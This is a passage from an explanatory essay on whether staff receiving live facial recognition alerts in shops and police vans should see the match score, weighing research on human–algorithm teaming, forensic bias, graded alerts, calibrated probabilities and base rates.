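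Evidence from face matching is more encouraging. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) took existing ratings from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners, and averaged each person's ratings with an algorithm's rescaled scores. They measured accuracy as the chance of rating a random same-person pair above a random different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The algorithm alone scored 0.947, and adding the ratings of a person who scored as low as 0.855 could still improve on that. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 0.855 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, the same as that of the worker in the example.

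However, 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the algorithm alone. The algorithm came from a 2015 paper and had a d′ of about 2.3. A current one would be more accurate, so more people would be too inaccurate by comparison for their ratings to help. None of the participants saw a score, because Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings and scores afterwards. Their results support combining the two sources of evidence, which a shop could do without showing the score, by asking the worker for a rating and having the software combine the two.

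### When both make the same mistakes

The square-root formula also assumes that the worker and the system make unrelated mistakes. Both are looking at the same two photographs, so this is unlikely. A poor image makes the comparison harder for both, and a close look-alike may fool both. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the best they can do together becomes:

team d′² = (h² + a² − 2ρha) / (1 − ρ²)

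At a correlation of 0.5, the worker and system in the example reach 2.90, so she adds almost nothing. The reason is easier to see if we write the increase in squared d′ over the system alone as (h − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²). This is zero when ρ equals h/a, here 0.52. At that point her judgement contains nothing useful that the score doesn't already contain. (Above it the formula rises again, but only for someone who can work out how much to count her own impression against the match, which no shop worker is going to do.)

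Mueller and colleagues asked 111 volunteers to rate the similarity of each pair of faces from 0 to 100 and compared the average ratings with a system's scores. The correlation was 0.54 for the 144 same-person pairs. It was 0.43 for the different-person pairs, but there were only 16 of these and the result was not statistically significant. When volunteers rated how sure they were that two photographs showed the same person, the correlations were about 0.5 for same-person pairs and between 0.27 and 0.40 for the others.

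A correlation of about 0.5 would leave no formal case for showing the score, but that figure comes from averaging over dozens of people, which removes the individual quirks and lapses of attention that affect the one worker who receives an alert. Mueller and colleagues also report how closely one half of the volunteers agreed with the other half, from which we can estimate a correlation of roughly 0.2 for a typical individual. The best possible d′ is then about 3.05, with 637 mistakes in 10,000 pairs compared with the system's 735. This is a rough estimate and rests mostly on same-person pairs, whereas false alerts come from different-person pairs. Still, it suggests that the worker has something to add, though much less than the simple formula predicts.

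The correlation between human and algorithm errors probably also depends on the product. The four algorithms in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues were about equally accurate, but on the hardest pairs reviewers had a d′ of 1.44 with one and 1.06 with another, whose mistakes looked convincing to people too. A shop that wants its staff to catch errors should prefer an algorithm like the first. Some systems occasionally match people who look obviously different, even a man and a woman, and a worker can reject such an alert whatever its score.

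Carragher and Hancock arranged for the system's errors to fall either on pairs that people find easy or on pairs that they find hard. By this reasoning, volunteers should have done better when the errors were easy to spot, but it made no difference. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, reanalysed the data from all five original experiments. According to Mueller and colleagues, the volunteers performed in line with some of the least efficient models of joint decision-making.

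Supporters of showing the score can point out that volunteers in four of those five experiments, including the one with easy and hard errors, saw only the system's answer. The poor results in those four are therefore hardly evidence against showing the score. The fifth experiment did show it, and is less helpful to their case.

Supporters of showing the score can also argue that it helps workers respond proportionately, even if they are bad at comparing faces. If a worker learns nothing from comparing the photographs herself, the score contains nearly all the evidence about whether they show the same person, and she needs it to decide how firmly to act. But the shop could use the same evidence without showing her the score, by raising the threshold so that only strong matches reach her phone.

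## The case for withholding the score

People who would withhold the score want the system to use it to decide which alerts to send, but not show it to the staff who receive them. They think the worker is there to catch the system's mistakes, and that she can do this only by forming her own opinion of the faces. If she sees on her phone that the match scored 0.92, she already has an answer before she looks at either picture.

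### A check that doesn't copy the system

In *Biased and Biasing*, a review of bias in forensic and legal work, Dror (2025) explains the value of independent checks with the "Swiss cheese" model from accident investigation. Each check is a slice with holes in it, and a mistake gets through only if the holes line up. That rarely happens when the checks are independent, but it becomes more likely when one checker influences the next, because their mistakes start to coincide.

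The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues saw no algorithm output and wrongly accepted 21% of the closest look-alikes. At that rate, a worker would approach 21 innocent people for every 100 false alerts involving such look-alikes. If seeing high scores led her to accept half of those alerts (an invented figure), she would approach 50, even though the system was no less accurate.

Dror reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from presenting a second firearms examiner's verification of the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting. The double review at British ports has a similar weakness, since the immigration officer sees an alert only after a police officer has accepted it.

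Dror also warns that courts can count the same evidence twice. If a DNA analyst knows that a witness has identified the suspect, the witness may influence the jury once in person and again through the analyst's opinion. A store manager could make the same mistake if she hears that the system found a match and the guard agreed, and thinks she has two independent opinions when the guard mostly relied on the score.

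If Dror is right, hiding the score is safer than showing it and warning staff not to rely on it. He argues that people can't overcome bias by willpower, and that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. But his examples come from laboratories, police work and courtrooms, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be in a shop.

Hiding the score also can't make the two checks fully independent, since the worker and the system still judge the same two images.

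### One threshold or several

Another argument for withholding the score is that the organisation has already decided how much risk to accept. Suppose a shop judges that approaching an innocent customer does an amount of harm A, and letting a real offender pass does an amount B. If p is the probability that an alert is correct, approaching does less harm than ignoring it when:

p > A / (A + B)

If the shop considers a wrongful approach four times as bad as a missed offender, staff should approach only when an alert is more than 80% likely to be correct. A shop that knew how often alerts at each score were correct could set its threshold at the score where that likelihood reaches 80%, and every alert would then justify an approach.

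Suppose the threshold is 0.64 and staff can see the scores. One guard ignores anything below 0.75, and another acts on every alert. The first has replaced the shop's judgement of the harms with his own, probably without realising it. Whether staff approach a customer then depends on who is on shift, and the shop's figures for how many offenders it catches are no longer accurate. A guard could also demand a higher score for some kinds of customer than for others, and a manager would struggle to notice.

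This argument assumes that somebody chose the threshold with the harms in mind. If an organisation kept the vendor's default, it made no such decision for its staff to undermine. Police forces also expect officers to reject some alerts that pass the threshold, so they use it to select faces for a second look, and officers still decide whether to approach. The argument is most persuasive where a shop wants workers to respond in the same way to every alert they accept.

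Supporters of withholding the score also doubt that untrained staff could use it in a few seconds. Scales differ between vendors, and an agency security guard might see two different scales in a week. He may also misread a score of 0.64 as a 64% chance that the match is right.

### Examining the evidence first

Forensic scientists have a procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, for keeping an examiner's judgement separate from information that might sway it. Dror and six colleagues set it out in 2015, and *Sequential Unmasking* lists their paper beside a 2008 letter on the same problem in DNA work.

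In fingerprint work, the examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that she can revise her notes afterwards, but she has to document the changes, and the procedure limits which ones she may make. If she saw the suspect's clear print first, she might begin to "find" its features in the smudged mark.

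A later version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, covers other kinds of information. It requires experts to start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

In a face alert, the camera image corresponds to the mark and the watchlist photograph to the suspect's print. A strict version of the procedure would show the worker the camera image, let her note what she could see, and then reveal the photograph. Shop alerts show both faces at once, so hiding the score adopts only the easiest part of the procedure. The rest would take most of the few seconds she has.

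It is also debatable whether the principle supports hiding the score permanently. A suspect's confession has no bearing on the ridges in a fingerprint, so the examiner never needs to know about it. But the match score comes from the two images the worker is comparing, and it is relevant to whether they show the same person. For relevant information that might bias the examiner, the later version recommends delay and careful records, so it would allow the worker to see the score after giving her own answer. Those who want to withhold it altogether can reply that, in a shop, the customer may have left by then.

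### Moving a fingerprint up and down the list

Police fingerprint databases return a list of candidates, with the most similar print first and a score beside each. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) examines whether this information biases the experts who use it. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), a report funded by the US Department of Justice, describes the research at greater length.

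The researchers gave 23 working fingerprint examiners the same 160 crime-scene marks, all of low or medium quality, each with a list of ten or twenty candidate prints. About half the lists contained the true match. The researchers placed it first, near the top, near the bottom or last, and its position on the same list could differ between examiners. The examiners had to judge every print on every list, making 2,400 comparisons each and 55,200 in all. They believed they were doing ordinary casework, so they had no reason to be unusually careful.

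The fingerprint examiners failed to identify 27.4% of the true matches. Overall, a match's position in the list made no significant difference to how often they missed it. They missed 26.2% of the matches in first place and 26.3% of those in last. But they spent longer on a match at the top of the list than on the same print lower down, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower in the list than one at the top.

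False identifications were rare, with 49 in the 55,200 comparisons, mostly of prints in first or second place. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one print on a list as the match, which can't be right and suggests a slip with the mouse. The other 12 still clustered near the top.

This clustering is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the software puts the most similar prints first, and those are the most likely to fool an examiner. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred on lists that also contained the true match lower down, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. Their reply isn't conclusive, because an examiner who fails to recognise a smudged true match can still mistake the closest look-alike for it, wherever the look-alike appears on the list.

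In two further experiments, the researchers changed the scores. Widening the gap between high and low scores in some lists had no overall effect on missed matches in either experiment. In one, the examiners missed more true matches when the researchers shuffled the prints so that each had another print's rank and score. In the other, the examiners spent longer on prints with higher scores. Dror and Wertheim conclude that scores affected the examiners less than rank did.

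These results are mixed for a shop. An alert shows only one candidate, so rank can't influence the worker. The examiners did not hurry the comparison when they saw a high score, although supporters of withholding the score fear that staff might. If anything, they spent less time on prints with low scores. A shop worker who did the same might dismiss alerts that had only just passed the threshold, which would let some offenders go but spare some innocent customers. However, a shop worker's circumstances are closer to those of the examiners who rushed, and rank influenced those examiners most.

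Dror and Wertheim note that a supplier could easily present the candidates in random order, but consider it "far from clear" that this would help, since the ranking may improve decisions more than it biases them. They do not recommend hiding anything, and call it premature to recommend best practice from their study alone.

### What examiners are told to do with scores

SWGFAST's *Position Statement on the Role of AFIS Ranks and Scores* (2011), from the working group that wrote standards for American fingerprint examiners, says that ranks and scores have no role in forming or stating a conclusion and are not a measure of probability. An examiner can follow this rule in her report and still be swayed by a score she saw, so some people want to remove it from the screen.

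The Dutch national police have gone further in shielding examiners from outside influence. According to Gibb and Riemen's *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023), the examiner analyses the mark before seeing the candidate's print and never sees a name. After a possible match, two more examiners analyse the mark without access to each other's work. If they disagree, three others may examine it again and discuss it. If those three can't agree, the most cautious opinion prevails.

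Even in this system, the candidate list showed the score. Gibb and Riemen report that the force was considering whether to remove it and shuffle the list, but wanted more research on how this would affect examiners. One concern was missed matches, because if 95% of matches appear in first place, examiners may pay little attention to the rest of the list.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe hiding all scores and shuffling the candidates as the most cautious approach to face searches. They found that randomly assigned scores changed how alike faces looked to volunteers, though not whom they identified. They would also accept revealing the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision. Ideally, a second qualified person would then check the result without knowing the first person's answer.

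This advice is for investigators searching a database, who can wait for a second reviewer. OSAC's guidance on live facial recognition applies more closely to the shop worker's situation. Its list of what an alert should contain omits the match score, but omitting the score is not the same as telling suppliers to hide it.

### The word "match" is already a verdict

The main objection to withholding the score is that the worker's comparison still isn't neutral. She knows from the alert that the system decided the two faces were alike, and the screen may say "match".

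Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much a verdict shown without a score can sway people. They gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and excluded 33 who had failed to match or tell apart some well-known celebrities. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The rest also saw a label with each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or another human. The researchers assigned the labels so that each pair appeared with both labels.

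| What the volunteers saw | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted | Same-person pairs correctly accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed the criterion (c), so volunteers who read "same person" were more willing to agree. Sensitivity (d′) was slightly lower with that label, but the difference was within the margin of error, and Howard and colleagues conclude that people examined the faces just as well. It made no difference whether the volunteers thought a computer or a person had supplied the label.

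An unscored alert can therefore bias the worker too, so withholding the score only partly keeps her judgement independent. Still, volunteers who read the label "same person" rejected three-quarters of the wrong pairs. The label weakened their check but did not make it useless, at least when they had unlimited time.

Supporters of withholding the score can also argue that an alert without a score influences workers equally every time, whereas a score influences them most when it is high. If a false alert has a high score, the two people probably look very alike, and the worker is already at risk of confusing them. Supporters could cite Shaun Thompson's resemblance to his brother as an example. The experiment by Howard and colleagues doesn't show how much influence a high score would add, because it didn't compare a label alone with a label and a score.

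A shop could at least change the alert's wording from "match" to "possible match: compare the faces". That would be easy to do, but the worker would still see the system's result.

### Planting alerts that are known to be wrong

A stronger reply is to include test alerts that deliberately show two different people. Reviewers who know about the tests can't assume that every alert is correct, and their answers to the tests measure how often they accept a wrong match.

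Stewart and Kukucka propose something similar for database searches. They would add lookalikes who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died, to the candidate list. An investigator who picks one has certainly made a mistake. Without these additions, every candidate is a possible suspect, and a wrong choice may never be noticed.

The method could work in a police van. The software would occasionally show the operator a camera image beside a photograph of someone who looks similar but is known to be a different person. If she accepted the match, the software would reveal that it was a test before she could send anything to the officers on the street. These tests would be most useful with an accurate system, because an operator who sees a false alert only once in several thousand has little reason to keep looking for one.

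Adding non-matches as tests may lead the operator to reject more true matches. Dror points out that people tend to miss things they rarely encounter, and the tests make true matches a smaller share of what she sees. She also has to spend time on the tests while real people are walking past the camera.

Planted alerts are much harder to justify on a shop floor, because the worker who receives one may start following a customer who resembles the person in the picture. The software could cancel the test as soon as she pressed "match", but she may set off before pressing anything. If the camera image shows someone who isn't in the shop, she will either waste time searching for him or learn to recognise the tests.

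Most shops would also have too few alerts to learn much. A shop with a dozen real alerts a week that added one test for every ten would need nearly ten months to run 50 tests. If staff wrongly accepted ten of them, the manager would estimate their error rate at 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points. That estimate would be an average for everyone who had carried the phone, including some who had since left.

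A shop could instead run the tests during training, when no customer is at risk. Gibb and Riemen suggest a similar exercise for fingerprint examiners, who would practise on close look-alikes and then review how they made any mistakes. The tests would show a manager which employees find face comparison hard. But staff would know they were being tested, and would probably look at the faces more carefully than they do when an alert arrives on a busy afternoon.

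## The case for showing something other than the raw score

Supporters of the third option see alternatives to showing staff the raw score or showing them nothing. They would translate the score, which isn't a probability, into something staff can act on. Alternatively, they would pass the score to someone better able to use it, or withhold the system's answer until the worker has compared the faces herself.

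### A few grades of strength

The simplest way to translate the score is into a grade. The screen can show an amber alert or "possible match" when the score is just above the threshold, and a red alert or "strong match" when it is much higher. The organisation chooses the score at which amber becomes red and tells staff what to do in each case. They might watch the customer after an amber alert and speak to him after a red one.

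Grades can keep most of the benefit of the full score. The worker with a d′ of 1.5, helped by a system with a d′ of 2.9, made 676 mistakes in 10,000 pairs when she saw only "match" or "no match" and 513 when she saw the full score. If the system also labels each match and non-match "strong" or "weak", with the boundaries in the best places, she makes about 543. The four labels therefore achieve about four-fifths of the full score's reduction in mistakes, again assuming that she makes perfect use of what she sees.

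Engineers call graded alerts "likelihood alarms" and have studied them for decades, mostly with people busy with another task. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz gave volunteers a tracking task as their main job. The volunteers also had to decide whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, while a simulated monitor alerted them to how likely a signal was. The experiment indicated that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alerts could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the load on it. This is encouraging for shop workers who receive alerts while serving customers.

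According to Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, three-stage alarms have since done better than yes-or-no alarms with a low threshold, because users responded differently to each stage and became better at telling true alerts from false ones. They compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with two yes-or-no alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold. They were concerned that four stages would be too many because users might simplify by treating the two lower stages alike and the two upper stages alike, which would turn the system back into a yes-or-no alarm with a high threshold.

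Staff who ignore every amber alert do much the same thing. In the example of 100 alerts, 20 of the 50 weak ones were correct, so a guard who ignores amber alerts misses 20 of the 65 people the shop wanted to find. A shop that considers a wrongful approach four times as bad as a missed offender doesn't want him to approach anyone at those odds anyway. But a police force looking for a dangerous suspect does want an officer to examine the faces. Critics of graded alarms in aviation have had a similar concern, that pilots would respond too slowly to a low-grade warning.

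If an organisation lowers its threshold and marks the extra alerts amber, those alerts still interrupt staff, because the phone buzzes and the worker has to stop what she is doing to look at it. Colcombe ran four experiments on a cockpit traffic alarm that interrupted people during a tracking task or a memory task. When the alarm gave more false alerts, people tracked less accurately and remembered less. Replacing a two-stage alarm with a three-stage one did not make up for the harm done by a lower threshold.

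None of these experiments used faces. They support showing busy people a small number of grades, but we can't tell from them whether a worker who sees "strong match" would then compare the two pictures properly.

### A scale with the threshold in a fixed place

A supplier can also keep the number but redraw the scale so that the threshold always falls at the same point, such as 50. If s is a match score at or above the threshold t, and the original scale ends at 1, one simple formula is:

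redrawn score = 50 + 50 × (s − t) / (1 − t)

With City Sentinel's threshold of 0.35, a match score of 0.36 becomes 51 and a score of 0.80 becomes 85. With the British police threshold of 0.64, a score of 0.66 becomes 53. Both thresholds become 50, so a guard who works with two products can tell that 51 and 53 only just passed without having to remember two thresholds.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a similar aid. They converted the system's distances into similarity percentages and explained that anything above 60% counted as a match.

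Redrawing the scale requires only the threshold and the range of the original score, not new data. But it clarifies only the bottom of the scale. An 85 looks like an 85% chance of a correct match, but the formula doesn't calculate that probability. Among matches scored 85, one product could also be right far more often than another.

The redrawn score can rise even when the faces are the same. If a police force lowers its threshold from 0.64 to 0.58 to look for a particular suspect, the redrawn score for a match score of 0.64 rises from 50 to 57. The match would look stronger to officers only because the force had chosen to accept weaker matches.

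### A calibrated probability

The more ambitious proposal is to tell staff how likely the match is to be correct. *PIC-Score* (Neto, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to work this out from match scores without retraining the face recognition system.

The method starts with many pairs of photographs that are known to show the same person. The software computes their match scores and draws a smooth curve, g(s), showing how common each score s is. It then draws a second curve, f(s), from pairs that show different people. (To draw each curve, it places a small bell curve over every score in the data and averages them.) For a new pair with score s, the probability depends on the heights of the two curves at that point:

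PIC-Score = g(s) / [g(s) + f(s)]

If a score of 0.66 is nine times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs, the converted score is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The conversion keeps the matches in the same order as long as a higher match score is always stronger evidence that the faces belong to the same person. It changes what staff see but doesn't make the system better at telling faces apart.

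The formula assumes that the two kinds of pair are equally common. This is far from true of a watchlist camera, but the base rate can go into the calculation. If π is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, and the two curves show the best score that each passer-by gets against the whole list, then:

probability of a correct match = π g(s) / [π g(s) + (1 − π) f(s)]

Suppose a score is 999 times as common among people on the watchlist as among everyone else. The match is 99.9% likely to be correct if half of passers-by are on the watchlist, but only 50% likely if one in 1,000 is. A supplier that assumed an equal split would therefore show a guard 99.9% when the correct figure could be 50%. Neto and colleagues point out that an organisation can enter the share for its own setting, such as a border, but a shop rarely knows how many of its customers are on the list, and the share may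 differ between a Monday morning and a Saturday night.

Neto and colleagues tested the method with five face recognition systems on four collections of photographs. They used half of each collection to draw the curves and the other half, which showed different people, to check the results. The stated probability differed from the true one by an average of 0.06 to 2.9 percentage points.

They also tested a confidence figure based on how far a score lies from the threshold, which is close to what a redrawn scale offers. Its average error was between 17 and 44 points, and it overstated the certainty of weak matches and understated that of strong ones. Another method used the whole system's error rate and gave strongly overconfident figures. A shop worker would make a similar mistake if she read a supplier's "99.98% accurate" as the chance that the alert on her phone was correct.

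PIC-Score is accurate on average, but some of its errors are large. With one system and a collection of news photographs, the worst gap between stated and true probability was 55 percentage points. Most pairs in that collection were easy, so few had middling scores, and the software had little data for estimating probabilities in that range. Workers most need a reliable probability when the score is middling.

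The tests were also easier than real use in a shop would be, because the curves were drawn and checked using data from the same collection. At the same false match rate, FaceNet, one of the systems, missed 71% of same-person pairs in a collection with many poor images and very young faces, but only 0.5% in a collection of clear frontal portraits. Curves drawn from the portraits would be badly wrong for the other collection, and probably for a camera above a shop door.

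PIC-Score can combine several scores by multiplying the heights of the curves, and Neto and colleagues suggest doing this with video frames. Two frames that each give 90% would together give almost 99%. But multiplying treats the frames as independent evidence. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart share the same glare and head tilt, so the second may add very little, and the combined probability would be too high.

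### A warning about the picture

Some matches are doubtful because the camera caught a blurred, dim or half-covered face. The system could measure image quality, for example by counting the pixels between the eyes, and attach a warning to the alert when the quality falls below a set level. But if a camera produces poor pictures all day, every alert from it will carry the warning and staff will stop reading it.

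Poor images may also make people depend more on the system. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan and colleagues (2022) showed volunteers pairs of faces with and without masks, along with a computer's verdict of "same person" or "different people". The verdict influenced them more when masks hid part of the faces. A worker who cannot see a face well has less evidence of her own to weigh against the alert, even though the software is usually less reliable with a poor image too.

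The experiment did not test warnings, only masks, and a warning might counteract the effect. It would probably work better if it gave an instruction instead of just describing the image. A worker who reads "Poor image: do not approach on this alert alone" knows what to do, whereas one who reads "poor image" might conclude only that looking for herself won't help.

### Giving the score to someone else

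A police force could show the score to the operator in the van and send only a decision to officers on the street. The operator could learn one scale properly and see enough alerts to become familiar with it.

Choosing the right operator would help as much as training her. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the ability to recognise faces is stable, largely genetic and unrelated to general intelligence, and selecting people who are good at it and training them makes errors much less likely. Identity Week's *study humans still trump machines on face recognition* reports that 27 trained forensic experts had a 7% error rate on the tests most like their daily work, compared with about 15% for untrained students.

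Kokje and colleagues cite a study of passport officers as evidence that neither regular practice nor training makes people better at comparing faces. The forensic experts' advantage may therefore owe a good deal to selection, or to much longer training than an operator would get. A force that wants a skilled operator should test its candidates rather than simply appoint the officer with the most experience in the van.

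Phillips and colleagues tested a rule that averaged a person's ratings with the algorithm's scores only if her accuracy was within 0.092 of the algorithm's 0.947, and otherwise accepted the algorithm's answer. Average accuracy rose to 0.969. But a computer did the averaging, and an operator who sees a score and decides for herself may not give it the same weight as her own judgement.

This arrangement still gives the officer on the street only someone else's verdict, and Howard and colleagues found that people were as ready to follow a label they believed came from a human as one from a computer. It also needs an operator, which most shops do not have.

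Automatic referral would need two thresholds so that a specialist sees only the doubtful cases. A match above the upper threshold goes straight to staff, a match between the two goes to a specialist, and anything below the lower one produces no alert. Neto and colleagues make a similar proposal that a low-confidence decision should go to a human operator or a more confident system.

Referral would catch many weak matches but few of the close look-alikes that people find hardest to reject, because their scores may be well above the upper threshold. If Shaun Thompson's resemblance to his brother produced a high score, a two-threshold system would have sent that alert directly to the officers. A force could also refer high-scoring alerts whenever a mistake would do serious harm, but it would soon be referring most of them.

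Asking the same person again might be cheaper than finding a specialist. The University of Adelaide's *Checking it twice* reports that combining two decisions by one person improved accuracy by around 6%, and combining three by around 8%. People did not get better with practice, but they sometimes changed their answers on hard pairs, and combining the answers evened out some of the mistakes. The participants repeated the whole task between answers, whereas a worker who has to answer again after ten seconds will probably just give the same answer.

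### Judging before the system answers

The remaining proposal is to have the worker compare the faces and give an answer before seeing the system's. This adapts the forensic principle of independent judgement to on-screen work. It could make people rely less on the system without making them more accurate, so experiments need to measure both reliance and accuracy.

Kokje and colleagues showed 86 volunteers 120 pairs of faces. The volunteers judged a third of the pairs without help. For another third, they saw the faces alongside the answer of a system that was right 92.5% of the time. For the rest, they answered first and saw the system's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their answer, and did so in 44% of the disagreements.

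| Out of every 10,000 answers | System's answer shown with the faces | System's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer from the system | 558 | 401 |
| Accepted a wrong answer from the system | 212 | 90 |
| Made the same mistake as the system without seeing its answer | n/a | 192 |
| All mistakes | 770 | 683 |

Volunteers were more accurate with either kind of help than with none, but the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant. The volunteers who judged first were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the system alone.

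Judging first more than halved the number of wrong answers that people accepted after seeing them. But when a volunteer and the system made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. If we count these cases, people ended up agreeing with a wrong system more often when they judged first, 282 times compared with 212.

Kokje and colleagues also let volunteers choose how much of the system's output to see. In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the system's answer, and did so for about 27% of pairs. They were no more accurate overall than when the answer was always visible, and they followed it more readily when they had asked for it. In another, 77 people always saw "match" or "mismatch" and could ask for the similarity percentage. They asked for it in 20% of cases when the system was wrong and 12% when it was right, so their doubts had some basis. Yet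 they did worse on the pairs where they asked, mainly because they rejected correct answers. A "show score" button on a worker's phone might have the same effect.

Tests under time pressure are closer to the conditions in a shop. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 volunteers pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the pair disappeared, the volunteers judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and then answered again.

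Volunteers' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's answer, with the largest gain when they had only two seconds to look, but it stayed well below the system's own accuracy at every viewing time. They also relied on the system more under time pressure, changing their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8% after a ten-second one.

When the system was wrong, its answer made the volunteers less accurate, even though they had already given answers of their own. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its starting level after two seconds' viewing and by 31% after ten, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference between the two times could be chance. Confident volunteers switched less often. Those who had guessed changed to the system's wrong answer in 33% of such cases, compared with 6.7% for those who were "definitely"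 sure.

Everyone in that experiment judged first, so it cannot show whether the order helped. An earlier thesis from the same university, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), compared 74 people who judged first with 74 who saw the system's answer alongside the faces. Judging first did not improve accuracy. When the system was wrong, those who judged first gave the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the others. The second group came from a previous study, so the comparison wasn't properly randomised.

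A further problem with watchlist cameras is that the alert itself reveals the system's answer. In all these experiments, the system could have answered either "same" or "different", so volunteers who judged first did not know its answer. A shop worker's phone buzzes only when the system has found a match. She can give her opinion before seeing the score, but she already knows the system's answer unless the shop mixes in test alerts that show two different people.

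### Seconds, specialists and local data

Judging first takes time that staff may not have. Hua and colleagues cite several studies in which people under no time pressure took five or six seconds per pair of faces. A customer walking at a normal pace covers about eight metres in that time. A second decision adds more, but in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people had to decide again only when they disagreed with the system, which happened on only about 15% of pairs. Grades, redrawn scores and probabilities take almost no extra time to read, which is a large part of their appeal.

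Keeping a specialist available for referrals is harder than finding the hours to review them. Facewatch's 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026 come to about 1,650 a day. If a fifth of them needed a specialist (an invented share) and each review took 30 seconds, the reviews would take less than three hours a day across all its shops. But someone skilled would have to be ready whenever any of those shops was open, and several alerts could arrive at once on a busy Saturday.

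To calibrate the scores, staff would have to find out whether each match was correct, including the ones they decided not to act on, and those customers have usually left without giving their names. A shop would need about 60 checked alerts marked 80% to confirm that such alerts are right about 80% of the time, give or take ten percentage points. If it receives a dozen alerts a week, spread evenly over five levels of probability, collecting those 60 would take about six months.

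A chain could collect enough results much sooner by pooling them from all its shops, but the curve relating scores to probabilities may differ between a shop with a bright entrance and one with a dark entrance. If the supplier updates its software in a way that changes the scores, the old probabilities no longer apply and the shop has to start collecting again.

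## What a match score means, and how people read it

A match score is useful to staff only if it helps them judge whether an alert is right. High-scoring alerts tend to be right more often than low-scoring ones. But how often alerts are right also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the camera, which no one can tell from the two photographs.

### The same score on a busy day and a quiet one

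Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera in a day and five of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of listed people and sends one false alert for every 5,000 other passers-by. On an average day it sends 4.5 correct alerts and 2 false ones, so 69% of its alerts are correct.

Suppose 10% of the correct alerts and 80% of the false ones score just above the threshold. An alert in that range is right 22% of the time, and a higher-scoring one 91%. If one listed person passes each day instead of five, these figures fall to 5% and 67%. The table gives the totals for 100 days at each rate.

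| | Five listed people a day | One listed person a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts just above the threshold | 45 correct, 160 false (22% right) | 9 correct, 160 false (5% right) |
| Higher-scoring alerts | 405 correct, 40 false (91% right) | 81 correct, 40 false (67% right) |
| All alerts | 450 correct, 200 false (69% right) | 90 correct, 200 false (31% right) |

These numbers follow from Bayes' rule, the same calculation that gives a calibrated probability. It is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

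odds that the alert is right = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of listed people who set off such an alert divided by the share of everyone else who do. In the example, 9% of listed people and 0.016% of other passers-by set off an alert just above the threshold, so the ratio is about 560. For higher-scoring alerts, the shares are 81% and 0.004%, so the ratio is about 20,000.

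On the busier day, the odds that a given passer-by is on the watchlist are 1 to 1,999 before any alert. The score multiplies those odds by 560, to about 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of 22%. On the quieter day, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same score raises the probability to only 5%.

The score is therefore informative, because a high score is about 36 times as strong as evidence as a low one. But the chance that an alert with a given score is right also depends on how many listed people come in. A guard who has learned that high-scoring alerts are nearly always right will be wrong about one in three of them when fewer listed people come in. High-scoring false alerts are also the ones people find hardest to reject by eye.

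### How realistic the example is

The split between low-scoring and high-scoring alerts is invented, but tests of the Corsight software used by Essex Police suggest that it is not exaggerated. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The software compared them with about 180,000 custody photographs. At Essex's threshold of 55, it produced seven false alerts. Five of those scored below 60, compared with only about 3% of the correct alerts.

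We can apply Bayes' rule to these results, again assuming that five of 10,000 passers-by are on the watchlist. For a watchlist of 18,000 images, an alert scoring between 55 and 60 would be right about one time in ten, and an alert scoring 60 or more about nine times in ten. These are rough estimates, since all seven false alerts came from three volunteers.

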